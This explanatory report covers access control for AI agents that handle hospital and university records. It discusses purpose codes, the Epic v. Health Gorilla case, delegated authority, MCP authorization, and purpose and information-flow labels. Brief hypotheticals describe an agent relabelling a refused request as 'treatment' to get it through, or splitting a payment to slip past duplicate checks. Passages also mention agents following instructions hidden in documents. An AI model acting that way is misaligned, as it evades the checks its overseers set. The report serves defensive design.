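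The frameworks do not vet requesters or monitor their access, as King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* (2026) explains. The intermediaries do, but they also compete for the customers they are supposed to check. The hospital has some reason to be suspicious of an unfamiliar clinic, but refusing too readily can break federal rules against *information blocking*, which means unreasonably interfering with the exchange of health records. According to the law firm, federal guidance says that interfering with "agentic artificial intelligence" could also break these rules. A hospital that refused every request from an agent would therefore be taking a legal risk.

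### Epic v. Health Gorilla

In January 2026, Epic, OCHIN (a health technology provider) and three health systems sued Health Gorilla, an intermediary under both frameworks, and several of its clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that the clients posed as healthcare providers, requested nearly 300,000 records for "treatment", and marketed them to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. They also allege that the clients used shell companies, fictitious websites and fake provider numbers, and uploaded clinically useless documents to appear to be treating people.

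One of the clients, RavillaMed, offers to manage the care of patients with long-term illnesses. The complaint alleges that in August 2025 RavillaMed obtained more than 17,000 records from hospitals and clinics that use Epic, and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. If each record belonged to a different patient, the August total would mean about 800 patients per working day. A large remote service might have that volume, but its staffing, appointments and bills would reflect it.

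Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. It says it suspended the connections in question and began investigating when it learned of the concerns. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Epic had bypassed the frameworks' dispute procedures. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*) that Health Gorilla was relying on a "lack of actual knowledge" of any wrongdoing, though it had a duty to know why clients were taking the data.

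Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using its market power to control access to records. That accusation deserves some weight because the two companies compete as intermediaries, though a company with a commercial motive for reporting abuse can still be right about it. In a separate lawsuit, a judge has allowed another data company, Particle Health, to pursue claims that Epic acted as a monopolist. But in the same ruling the judge called a corrective plan that Carequality had imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable", according to an Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*.

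The clearest evidence so far comes from a client called GuardDog Telehealth, which settled in March. It admitted that the care it had planned to provide "did not happen", and that its business had been requesting and summarising records and giving them to law firms. It also said it believed this was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reports that the settlement permanently bars GuardDog from requesting or using records through Carequality and requires it to delete those it has. GuardDog paid no damages, and its admissions do not bind the other defendants, as healthapiguy points out in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, a newsletter on health data.

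Days later, GuardDog and Health Gorilla issued a joint statement that seemed to contradict the settlement. A co-owner of GuardDog said that the patients had signed authorisations and that its services were for treatment, whether or not a patient had also hired a lawyer. Health Gorilla said GuardDog had told it the same in 21 recorded meetings. If the patients authorised the release, GuardDog might have been able to obtain the same records lawfully without using the treatment code. The recorded assurances are poor evidence of treatment because they come from the company whose purpose is in doubt.

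Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, in June. Epic had accused SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records, but SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). The name on a request may therefore be as unreliable as its stated purpose.

As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether the remaining allegations are true or whether to dismiss the case. The latest ruling, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) of 7 August, is procedural. It brought nine of the lawsuits that patients have filed before one federal judge in Florida. The panel said it intends to add Epic's case, though the parties can object. Some of the patients are also suing Epic and hospitals for releasing the records, so the court may have to consider how far a hospital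 can rely on a code that someone else entered.

Olsen (2026) reports in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* that the federal health technology regulator awarded a new contract in June for overseeing TEFCA's data-sharing rules.

### Checking a declared purpose

A purpose code proves only that the requester entered it. It still shows an honest requester which rules apply, and it gives the hospital a record to rely on if the stated purpose turns out to be false. Epic could hardly sue for fraud over requests that had never included a purpose. But the hospital can't use the code to distinguish an honest request from a false one, because both include the word "treatment".

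Health Gorilla (2026) said that the concerns in the case involved less than 0.03% of the records exchanged on the networks. If 0.03% of treatment requests are false, the chance that a given request is false is still 0.03% after the hospital's software reads the code.

Independent evidence can change the chance that a request is false. Suppose the hospital can find a matching appointment or referral for 90% of honest requests but only 5% of false ones. False requests lack a match 9.5 times as often as honest ones. But honest requests are so much more common that a request with no match still has only about a 0.28% (one in 350) chance of being false. Refusing every unmatched request would be a bad rule because it would delay care for about 350 patients for every false request it stopped.

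The same evidence is much stronger when someone examines all of a company's requests together. An honest clinic would have about 1,000 requests without a match out of 10,000, while a company that treated nobody would have about 9,500. An intermediary could notice that difference within days and suspend the company without delaying anyone else's requests.

The evidence has to come from someone other than the requester, since a company that can invent a website can also invent an appointment.

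| Evidence | Who could confirm it | What it adds | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The patient | The clinic expects this patient at a particular time | Which parts of the record the clinic needs |
| Referral | The doctor who made it | Another professional sent the patient there | Anything about patients who come without one |
| Care relationship | The patient, or an insurer that has paid for earlier visits | The clinic has treated this patient before | Whether this request is for that care |

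None of this evidence limits what a recipient does with the records afterwards. A real clinic with a real appointment could still sell Ines's chart. Emergencies also need an exception, because Ines might arrive unconscious and without an appointment. The hospital could release her records at once and check for a bill or a treatment note the following week.

Don Rucker, a former national coordinator for health IT, argues in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues* that nobody should receive data without a signed agreement and permission from the patient, insurer or provider. This would replace a declared purpose with a decision by someone who has a relationship with the patient. It could slow urgent care if nobody was available to give permission.

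TEFCA already lets patients request their own records. Oscar Health, an insurer, uses this route to bring members' records into its app and supply them to its AI, Oswell (Pennic, 2026, *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records*). The patient's agreement is better evidence of a request's purpose than a code the company enters itself. But members may think of the app as a convenience and not consider that the company behind it also decides which treatments to pay for.

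Independent evidence of a request's purpose matters more when an agent sends the request, because the purpose code may be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive. Suppose a clinic uses one agent to prepare for appointments and to chase unpaid bills, and a developer has set its purpose code to "treatment". Its billing requests will also be labelled as treatment. An agent that chooses its own code could cause a similar problem if a hospital refuses its "payment" request and it tries again with "treatment".

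To prevent this, the clinic could have ordinary software set the code based on the task and attach a reference to the appointment or referral that prompted the request. Epic's software already searches for records the evening before an appointment, so in those cases the appointment is on file before the request is made. The hospital's software could check a referral against the referring doctor's system in seconds, at any hour and for every patient on the list. If the agent then asked for the chart of someone with no appointment, referral or unpaid bill, the clinic's software could hold the request until an employee explained it.

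## Giving an agent an identity and limited authority

Software can refuse an agent's request, or hold it for an employee, only if it can identify which agent sent the request, on whose behalf, and what both are allowed to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) divides recent work on this problem into four parts: writing the rules, establishing who is acting and with what authority, checking each action, and controlling where data go afterwards (information-flow control), which depends on labels that travel with the data. The first three parts depend on accounts, permissions and checks, which institutions already use for their staff.

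### Roles, service accounts and the confused deputy

Most institutions start with *role-based access control*, which dates from the 1990s. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "success coach", and then gives people the role. When a coach leaves, the administrator takes the role away from that person instead of removing dozens of permissions one by one.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that this method implicitly assumes software running under a role will behave as the role's designer expected. The screen a coach uses to look up a student runs the same query every time, but an agent with the coach role composes its own queries, so it could combine the role's permissions in ways nobody considered.

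The easiest way to connect an agent is through a *service account*, which belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose Ines's university gives its agent one account that can read every student record, because coaches, housing staff and financial aid officers will all use the agent. Ruth, Ines's success coach, asks the agent about Colin, who isn't one of her students. Her own login would show her nothing about him. But the database checks the agent's permissions, not Ruth's, so it returns his record and the agent passes it on to her.

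Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

The text an agent reads can influence what it does. A case note or uploaded document may contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, whether or not its author meant it as one. An institution should assume its agent will sometimes follow such text, and limit the damage if it does.

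Giving the agent Ruth's permissions would protect Colin but still give the agent too much authority. Ruth can read the grades, holds and advising notes of 1,200 students, email all of them and place advising holds. An agent with the same permissions, working on one email, could by mistake write to all 1,200 or quote a note about a family illness. Ruth could make those mistakes too, but she works slowly enough that she would probably notice after the first few.

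### Three limits at once

*Delegated authority* is the part of a person's permissions that an agent may use for a given task. A sound rule for setting it is to allow only what three separate limits all permit:

effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ grant for the task

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The *ceiling* is the most the institution will let this agent do for anyone, and the *grant* is what the current task needs. Each limit can only shrink the result. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that uses a version of this rule, combining the user's permissions, the agent's role and the circumstances of the task.

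Suppose that on Monday morning Ruth asks the agent to draft emails to her students who have not logged in to the learning platform for two weeks. There are 60 of them, including Ines.

| | Ruth's permissions | Agent's ceiling | Monday's grant | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Her 1,200 students | All 40,000 students | Anyone with no login for 14 days | 60 of Ruth's students |
| Fields | Names, logins, holds, grades, advising notes | Names, logins, holds, grades | Names, last login, holds | Names, last login, holds |
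| Operations | Read, email, add notes, place advising holds | Read, draft, log contacts, email with approval | Read, draft, email with approval | Read, draft, email with approval |
| Period | While she is a coach | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Until 5 p.m. on Monday | Until 5 p.m. on Monday |

The agent first requests the date of Ines's last login. All three limits permit this, so the platform returns the date.

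It then requests Ruth's advising notes on Ines, which might explain the absence. Ruth can read the notes, but they are above the agent's ceiling, so the software blocks the request. If Ines told Ruth last week that she would be away for a funeral, the draft won't account for that and will seem careless unless Ruth remembers and rewrites it.

Finally, the agent tries to send the email. The ceiling requires approval for that, so the software holds the message and shows Ruth the text and the recipient. The protection then depends on how carefully she checks both.

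Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. With such an approval, Ruth could add grades to Monday's grant, because her own permissions and the agent's ceiling both include them. She couldn't add the advising notes, because the ceiling excludes them and only the university can raise it.

The permissions a grant must include also depend on how the agent does the task. It could ask the learning platform for only the list of 60 students, or download the full records of all 1,200 and send them to an outside analysis service. The second plan might need every permission it includes, even though the task doesn't require them. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing grant and ask for more permissions only if it finds none.

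### One request from login to revocation

The request for Ines's last login involves more steps than Ruth would see:

1. Ruth signs in through the university's *identity provider*, the service that handles logins for all its systems.
2. The agent's software presents proof of her login along with its own credentials. It receives a *token*, a piece of data that other systems accept as evidence of permission. The token identifies both Ruth and the agent.
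3. The token has a narrow *scope*. It permits reading login dates on the learning platform for one hour, and no other system will accept it.
4. The tool that fetches login dates checks that the token is genuine and current, that it is for this platform, and that it covers this operation.
5. The platform checks the record itself. Ines must be one of Ruth's students and on Monday's list, and the login date must be a permitted field.
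6. A log entry records the time, the task, Ruth, the agent, and the field it read about Ines.
7. When the task ends, or Ruth changes jobs, the university withdraws the grant and the identity provider stops issuing tokens for it.

The token has to identify both Ruth and the agent. If it identified only the agent, the confused deputy problem would return. If it identified only Ruth, the log would show her opening 60 records in a few seconds, and the university could not block the agent without blocking her too.

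Permission to "read login dates" covers every student's login dates, so the system also needs to check which student's record the agent is requesting. This check is easy to leave out because the token already looks sufficient. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in network management, where an agent allowed to query any device could have mapped the entire network. In their system, most refusals came from checks on the particular values in a request.

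Withdrawing a grant may not stop a token that is already in use, because many systems accept a token until it expires without checking again with the identity provider. Tokens with short lifetimes stop working sooner. The institution can also keep reusable credentials away from the language model. In some of the designs that Zhou and Zhang survey, an intermediary holds the credentials and makes the calls, so nothing the agent reads can make it reveal them.

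### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Many agents connect to their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The university could put an *MCP server* in front of its learning platform to offer functions such as "get last login" to any agent that uses the protocol.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July release, builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act for someone without knowing their password. It mainly covers how the agent gets a token and how the server checks it. When an agent's software lacks permission for an operation, the server can reply with the required scope. The software then requests a token for that server, which must reject tokens meant for other servers.

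Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to the systems behind it. The server needs a separate token for each system. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July version as a response to confused-deputy failures and to servers accepting tokens meant for other servers.

The protocol leaves much of the rest to the institution. Authorisation is optional, and the OAuth rules apply only to servers that agents reach over the web. A server on the same computer as the agent takes its credentials from its local environment. The protocol doesn't define what a scope such as "read files" includes, so the university itself has to enforce Ruth's list of students, the exclusion of advising notes and the Monday deadline. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) concludes that the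 July changes apply established identity practices to agents and do not replace an organisation's own identity management.

If an agent needs another permission halfway through a task, its software requests a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. This keeps a long task from failing when it returns to an earlier step, but the agent accumulates permissions, which loosens the limits on its authority. A university can counter this by starting each task with a fresh grant.

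By default, each employee authorises each server separately. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated prompts are a major complaint in large organisations, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them. An optional extension moves this decision from the employee to the identity provider. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) reports that the extension became stable in June and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta are adopting it.

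With the extension, Ruth signs in once. The identity provider checks whether coaches may use the learning platform's server and, if so, issues a signed statement, which the agent's software exchanges for a token. The platform can still apply its own rules before granting the token, as Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, does in its version.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation through the identity provider as immediate. But in its sequence, the identity provider decides before the server's side issues a token, and the agent then uses that token repeatedly. A university should therefore test whether revocation also stops tokens already in use.

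Wei and Xiong cite a measurement from May 2026 that found 7,973 live servers on the internet, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. Researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. These figures show that using the protocol doesn't by itself protect anything, but they don't measure how many universities or hospitals expose records, because some of the open servers may offer only harmless public data.

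US government guidance is at an early stage. NCCoE, a federal cybersecurity centre, is still asking for comments on what its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* should cover.

### Why permission to read is not permission to send

An agent allowed to read about the hold on Ines's account needs separate permission to tell anyone about it. Zhou and Zhang treat reading a record, passing it to an outside service, sharing a draft with another agent and delivering the result as separate decisions. If the agent uses an outside service to translate its email to Ines about the hold, it discloses the hold to that service before Ruth has approved anything.

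Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a request to another, even if every system works correctly. Suppose Ruth approves one particular email to Ines. The agent's software records the approval accurately, then requests a token that permits "sending mail". The mail server checks the token and finds it valid. But the token doesn't specify the recipient or text Ruth approved, so the server would also accept it for a message to Ines's father or for different text.

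Zhou and Zhang apply the requirement to the whole chain: the technical controls must make possible only effects that the approved policy permits. The controls may allow less than the policy does, though this prevents some useful work. One design in their survey meets this condition by having a custodian hold the credentials and carry out only the operation that matches the user's approval. In Ruth's case, the custodian would send only that text, and only to that address.

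The same reasoning applies to information the agent finds while working. The agent can take Ines's email address from the student directory, because the grant already permits an email to Ines. An instruction in her file to send a copy to somebody else would add a recipient, which a document has no authority to do. To enforce this, the software has to track where each piece of information came from and which decisions information from that source may determine.

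### How approvals go stale

Suppose Ruth approves an email about the hold late on a Friday, and the agent queues it for Monday. If the bursar lifts the hold before then, the email Ruth approved will be out of date. Before sending it, the software should check again that the hold exists, that Ruth is still Ines's coach and that nobody has withdrawn the grant.

When agents delegate work to other agents, cryptographic tokens can ensure that each agent passes on no more authority than it has, but they do not track how much of that authority is used in total. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both can stay within their own limits and still buy two items between them, one more than the first agent was allowed.

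The same could happen with money for students. If a financial aid officer authorises one $500 emergency payment to Ines, two agents could each make it. A single agent could also pay twice if the first payment goes through but the request times out and the agent tries again.

Ordinary payment software handles this by reserving the money before anyone acts and giving every attempt at a payment the same identifier, so the finance system can recognise a repeat. Agents make this harder because they may change their approach after a failure. If an agent splits the $500 into two payments of $250, or uses a different tool, the new attempt no longer looks like a repeat.

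Revoking the agent's access can stop it from reading Ines's record again, but doesn't delete what it has already copied. A payment request that has already reached the finance system may still go through unless that system can cancel it. If the university doesn't know whether the payment went through, it has to check the finance system before treating the $500 as unspent.

### What enforcement has achieved in tests

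Malik and colleagues report on eight months of use at Microsoft, where more than 20 agents help manage computer networks. The software checks each request at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function, the values in the request and the circumstances. For example, it can let an agent act on no more than ten devices, and only during a current incident. Agents can change the core systems only by handing the work to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested.

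The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to exceed permissions, and the paper reports no unauthorised changes. This is limited evidence that the controls work, because agents had no direct way to change the core systems, and the count excludes any attempt the software failed to recognise. Checks took only 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or about one a day at the reported volume.

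The user must also have an active session, which makes it difficult to handle incidents outside working hours. Under the same rule, a coach's agent could not look for absent students overnight.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) works at a lower level, by restricting the MCP servers that agents use. Each server must declare what it needs, such as reading files or using the network, much as a phone app does. It then runs in an isolated container that blocks everything else.

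The researchers generated these declarations automatically for 296 popular servers. They also examined 48 of the servers by hand, and the automatic declarations matched their own on 96.5% of individual permissions. They asked 96 developers to check a declaration; 17 accepted it, four rejected it, and most never replied.

In security tests with 15 malicious or vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped all the attacks from nine and some from a tenth. It blocked a server from contacting an undeclared address, but it could not prevent misuse of a connection that the server legitimately needed. Isolation delayed a server's start by up to about 0.4 seconds and each later operation by less than a millisecond.

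The misuse that AgentBound cannot prevent may matter most for pooled records. A server that fetches student records needs access to the student database, so AgentBound would let it fetch Colin's record as readily as Ines's. A university would still need to control access to individual records.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to write the grant for each task automatically. Their software turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate of what the request justifies, hides the tools the agent does not need, and checks every call against the certificate. If the user asks the agent to enter 23.50, the certificate does not allow it to enter 2,350. For "find the duplicate records and delete the one I approve", the software issues one certificate for searching and, only after the user has chosen a record, another for deleting it. Text in attachments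 cannot expand what a certificate allows.

In 306 trials with language models, most of which repeated 34 invented tasks across models, the software completed no unsafe action. But at rates of 9% to 27%, it accepted authority that it should have refused, always as a draft that it did not carry out. A further correction removed those drafts but substantially reduced the useful work done. The main difficulty was interpreting the request precisely enough. With this design, Ruth would sometimes receive a draft that should not exist and would have to reject it herself.

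### Workday's agents

Workday's personnel software applies similar rules, according to its July administrator guide (Workday, 2026). Its *Agent System of Record* is a register of an employer's agents, including ones from other companies. Each entry lists the agent's skills and the tools it may use for them. Workday creates an account for each agent, or two if the agent works in both of the modes the software supports.

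In *delegate mode*, the agent acts for a user, and Workday checks both that the user belongs to a group that may use the skill and that the user has permission for the underlying data and action. The second check extends to individual fields. In the guide's example, only recruiters may ask a recruiting agent to open a job requisition, even if other employees have permission to open one themselves. An employee who may use an agent still cannot make it do something that only managers may do.

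Workday describes this as the intersection of the user's permissions and the agent's allowed skills, which covers two parts of the three-part rule. A narrow skill provides some of the limits of a task grant, but not all of them. One sample agent in the guide looks up workers and changes their job titles. If Colin's manager asks it to change Colin's title and it selects a colleague with a similar name, both checks could pass because the manager is allowed to change either title. The employer would have to rely on its usual approval chain to catch the mistake.

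In *ambient mode*, the agent runs on a schedule or in response to an event, without a user. Workday then checks only the agent's own permissions. This is useful for overnight work, but it brings back the main weakness of a service account, since anyone who can read the results may see data that their own login would not show them. Workday reduces the risk by requiring an administrator to grant an ambient agent access to each protected area. An employer should also restrict who receives the agent's output.

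For delegated work, the audit log lists the agent as the account that acted and the employee as the person it acted for. For ambient work, the log lists only the agent, so an investigator who wants to know why the agent acted has to look up who configured it.

An administrator can deactivate an agent, which hides it from users. Tokens for Workday's own agents last up to 60 minutes. The guide lists the lifetime of tokens for other companies' agents as four hours in one place and 60 minutes in another, and customers cannot yet change that lifetime. Someone who steals a token could reuse it until it expires. Workday cannot detect the theft for its customers, who would have to disable the agent's access themselves.

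It is hard to know how many institutions enforce limits like these. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) covers a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security, of 2,254 IT and security leaders. Of these, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only about 51% said it checked access against the policy in real time. About 58% could automatically end an agent's access after a session.

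These figures are weak evidence because Delinea profits from concern about the problem and the respondents were describing their own organisations. The survey also found that 87% had "experienced or suspected" an incident in which AI accessed more sensitive data than it needed, but that figure combines confirmed incidents with suspected ones. A gap between having a policy and enforcing it is plausible, but its size is uncertain. A university could measure its own gap by listing every agent credential that still works on a day when no agent has a task.

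## Attaching permitted purposes to data and to what is inferred from it

Ruth's grant for Monday limits which students and fields her agent can reach, but the learning platform runs the same check whether the agent requests a login date to offer tutoring or to start a withdrawal. *Purpose-based access control* adds a check that compares the declared purpose of a request with the purposes permitted for the data. Database researchers developed the basic method in the 2000s, and LinkedIn and Meta now use versions of it on a very large scale. Agents make it harder to apply because they mix data from many sources and draw conclusions that nobody has labelled with permitted purposes.

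### A purpose as a database rule

Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues argued in *Hippocratic Databases* (2002) that protecting privacy should be one of a database's basic functions. As Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues summarise the method in *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026), an organisation tags data with permitted purposes when collecting the data, and the database filters each query against those tags. The 2002 paper offered only a "strawman design" and a list of unsolved problems.

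Byun, Bertino and Li made the idea precise in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*. They arrange purposes in a tree (PT), with broad purposes above narrow ones. Each piece of data has an *intended purpose* (IP) with two parts: the allowed purposes (AIP) and the prohibited ones (PIP). Each query has an *access purpose* (AP). The database permits access under this rule:

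AP ⇒ₚₜ IP if and only if AP ∉ PIP\* and AP ∈ AIP\*

The stars extend each set along the tree. AIP\* contains the allowed purposes and everything below them. PIP\* contains the prohibited purposes and everything below or above them. It includes the purposes above because a person who obtains data for a broad purpose could use the data for the prohibited part of that purpose. In an example on a poster by Byun, access for one kind of email complies with the rule, but access for marketing in general does not.

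Suppose Ines's university has five purposes:

- Student services
  - Support
    - Tutoring
    - Financial aid
  - Discipline

Labels can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. Here the university labels columns and rows, and a query can read a cell only if both labels allow it. Omar has asked the university not to contact him about tutoring, and there is a complaint against him. Lena has not applied for financial aid.

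| Label on | Allowed | Prohibited | Purposes that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Student services | None | All five |
| Last login | Student services | Discipline | Support, tutoring, financial aid |
| Family income | Financial aid | None | Financial aid |
| Complaint | Discipline | None | Discipline |
| Ines's row | Support | None | Support, tutoring, financial aid |
| Omar's row | Support, discipline | Tutoring | Financial aid, discipline |
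| Lena's row | Tutoring | None | Tutoring |

An agent now asks for the name, last login, family income and complaint of every student. If its purpose is tutoring, the software rewrites the query before running it:

```
SELECT name, last_login,
       NULL AS family_income, NULL AS complaint
FROM students
WHERE row_allows('tutoring')
```

The word NULL leaves a field blank, and `row_allows` stands for the compliance rule applied to each student's row. The same request returns different results for each purpose:

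| Purpose | Student | Last login | Family income | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | Ines | 3 November | Blank | Blank |
| Tutoring | Lena | 5 November | Blank | Blank |
| Financial aid | Ines | 3 November | $41,000 | Blank |
| Financial aid | Omar | 17 November | $28,000 | Blank |
| Discipline | Omar | Blank | Blank | Noise in a residence hall |

An agent that declares a broader purpose sees less data. If it declares "support", it sees only Ines's name and last login, because Omar's objection to tutoring also blocks any broader purpose that includes tutoring. If it declares "student services", it sees no one's data. This reverses the usual incentive to describe a purpose as broadly as possible, provided that whoever labels the data chooses specific purposes.

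The software also has to hide restricted data before it applies a query's conditions. Suppose a tutoring agent asks for the names of students who have a complaint against them. If the database searches the unmasked complaints column and blanks it only afterwards, the list of names still reveals who has a complaint.

Large numbers of rules can slow a database. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine-Grained Access Control Policies in Relational Database Management Systems* (2025) notes that people on a campus may set rules by time, location and purpose, and that 1,000 of these rules can add as many as 3,000 conditions to a query. A university with 40,000 students could not practically add a separate condition to a query for each student's preferences.

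### LinkedIn's Data Guard

LinkedIn lets its members decide, for example, whether it may use their employer's name to choose advertisements. *Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applies these choices across its data warehouse. Staff who produce a table attach labels such as "employer" to its fields. A policy combines a purpose, a label and a condition. One policy allows a query for advertising to read the employer field only if the member has agreed.

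Data Guard turns the policies into *views*, which are saved queries that return the original table without the forbidden data. When a program queries a table, the software gives it the view for that program's purpose. Engineers don't have to rewrite the program, because the view has the same columns as the table. According to Tran and colleagues, earlier purpose-based systems could only hide whole rows. Such a system might return no students for the tutoring query above, since the query requested every student's income. Data Guard can blank one field, or even one item in a list within a field.

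In the American health networks, the requester enters the purpose code. LinkedIn instead attaches the purpose to the service account that a program uses, so the program cannot choose a more convenient purpose for each query. Someone could still assign the wrong purpose to an account, but that is one decision to check instead of thousands. A university that followed LinkedIn's design would need separate accounts for tutoring and withdrawals, even if the same language model did both jobs.

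Data Guard keeps a compressed list of the members who agreed or the members who refused, whichever group is smaller. This avoids searching a table of settings for every query, which would be slow with more than a billion members. A list of 200 million members takes up about 134 megabytes, which fits in a computer's memory.

In case studies of some critical uses, the views increased processor time by 13.2% on average. The increase grows with the number of policies and with how deeply a field is nested in a record. Removing rows can reduce a query's processor time, because there is less data to process. For a university, with far fewer people to check, the added processor time would probably matter less than the work of labelling hundreds of systems.

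### Meta's Policy Zones

Data Guard controls what a program reads. If the program saves its results in a new table, somebody has to label that table too. Meta's Policy Zones makes the restrictions follow the data automatically where it can.

Meta (2024) explains the system with an imaginary rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. Engineers label the data's source with this rule. If a program reads from the source and tries to write to an unlabelled log, the software reports a violation. The engineer can then label the log, which extends the restriction to it, or block the transfer. If no banana data reach the log, the engineer can record that and let the program run. Meta first runs each new rule in a logging mode that reports violations without blocking anything, and enforces the rule once engineers have dealt with them.

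In Meta's data warehouse, software reads each query to work out which tables feed which results. Meta (2025) requires the restrictions on a result to be at least as strict as those on its sources. Before the query runs, one service checks this and issues a signed token, which a second service checks when the query opens a table. Machine learning models also carry the labels of their training data, so a spam filter that Meta trains on message delivery times and similar data is labelled "messaging data" too. According to InfoQ (2026), Meta also uses these controls for generative AI products, where the controls can log a transfer, block it or send it by an approved route.

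| | Data Guard | Policy Zones |
|---|---|---|
| What staff label | Tables, columns, rows, cells and parts of cells | Mainly tables, columns and rows |
| Where the check runs | When a program opens a table | Before a query runs, and when it opens a table |
| Scale | Over 4,000 tables, 50 purposes and 20,000 table accesses a day | Millions of datasets and tens of millions of data flows a day |
| Overhead | 13.2% more processor time on average in the case studies | "Prohibitively high" at first, then 10 times more efficient |
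| Work by hand | Labelling fields, writing and reviewing policies | Labelling sources, repairing data flows, reviewing exceptions |

Automation still left manual work. Meta says that implementing and auditing a complex rule may take hundreds or thousands of engineers, and that connecting Policy Zones to its major systems took years. Engineers found the early labels confusing and later had to clean up their mistakes. Tools that suggest labels and simulate the effects of a new rule have since greatly reduced the work.

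The software also cannot fully trace how some programs process data. For those programs, Meta still keeps data for different purposes apart. Universities and hospitals would probably have this problem more often, since they buy most of their systems from suppliers and cannot add checks inside them.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. They show that purpose checks can run at very large scale with tolerable overhead, but neither company reports how often a forbidden use gets through.

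### Labels that follow the data

Policy Zones is an example of information-flow control, and its labels also apply to anything computed from the data. Agents need this because they rarely pass on a record unchanged, but instead summarise it, calculate with it or mention it to another agent.

Suppose the university calculates a risk score for Ines from attendance registers, which it may use for tutoring and discipline, and from sick notes, which it may use for tutoring and financial aid. The score inherits both sets of restrictions, so only the shared purpose remains:

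{tutoring, discipline} ∩ {tutoring, financial aid} = {tutoring}

Without this rule, the conduct office could learn something about Ines's health from a number in an ordinary-looking column. But if an analyst improves the score by adding family income, which the university may use only for financial aid, the rule leaves no permitted purpose, so nobody may use the score.

Meta calls the build-up of restrictions *label creep*. It gets worse as an agent combines more sources. If each source has an independent 80% chance of allowing tutoring, a summary that draws on ten sources has only an 11% chance of being available for tutoring.

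A language model adds to the problem because anything it has read may influence what it writes next. If the software keeps one label for the whole conversation, an agent that opens a sick note must treat every email it writes afterwards as health data, even one about library opening hours.

Researchers have therefore tried to track smaller pieces of data, and Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems. In one of them, CaMeL, a language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task. Another model, which cannot use tools, reads the documents and extracts values from them. The software that runs the program records which sources each value depends on and checks each tool call against the rules before it runs. An email about library hours therefore carries no health label, even if the agent read a sick note earlier. Another system, Fides, tracks how confidential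 and how trustworthy data are, and lets the agent inspect data selectively.

In its developers' 2025 tests on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel work, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop of seven percentage points is small compared with the benefit of stopping hidden instructions in a document from redirecting the agent. But AgentDojo tests resistance to such attacks, not compliance with an institution's purposes, and a university's labels could block much more of the work.

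LLMbda, another system in the survey, has a computer-checked mathematical proof, instead of a test score, that its labels limit how protected inputs can affect visible outputs. The proof applies to a formal model of an agent, so a real system gets the same protection only if it matches that model and its labels are right.

### Releasing data from their labels

Strict inheritance would sometimes stop institutions from doing what the data are for. If Ines gets extra time in exams because of a medical condition, her tutor needs to know about the extra time but not the diagnosis. The entry "25% extra time" comes from a medical letter, so strict inheritance would hide it from the tutor too.

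The usual solution is *declassification*, an authorised exception that releases specified information from its restrictions. Here, the rule could allow the disability office to release only the amount of extra time from the letter, for tutoring and exams. A related exception, *endorsement*, lets less trusted data affect a protected decision. For example, a form that Ines uploads could change her address after a clerk checks it.

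Meta calls its version reclassification and controls it separately from the labels. Depending on the data, an engineer may need an expert's approval or a technique such as *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. Meta first tried to write every exception into the policies, but the policies became so complicated that engineers struggled to work out why the software had blocked something. Meta then moved to simple labels with separate release rules.

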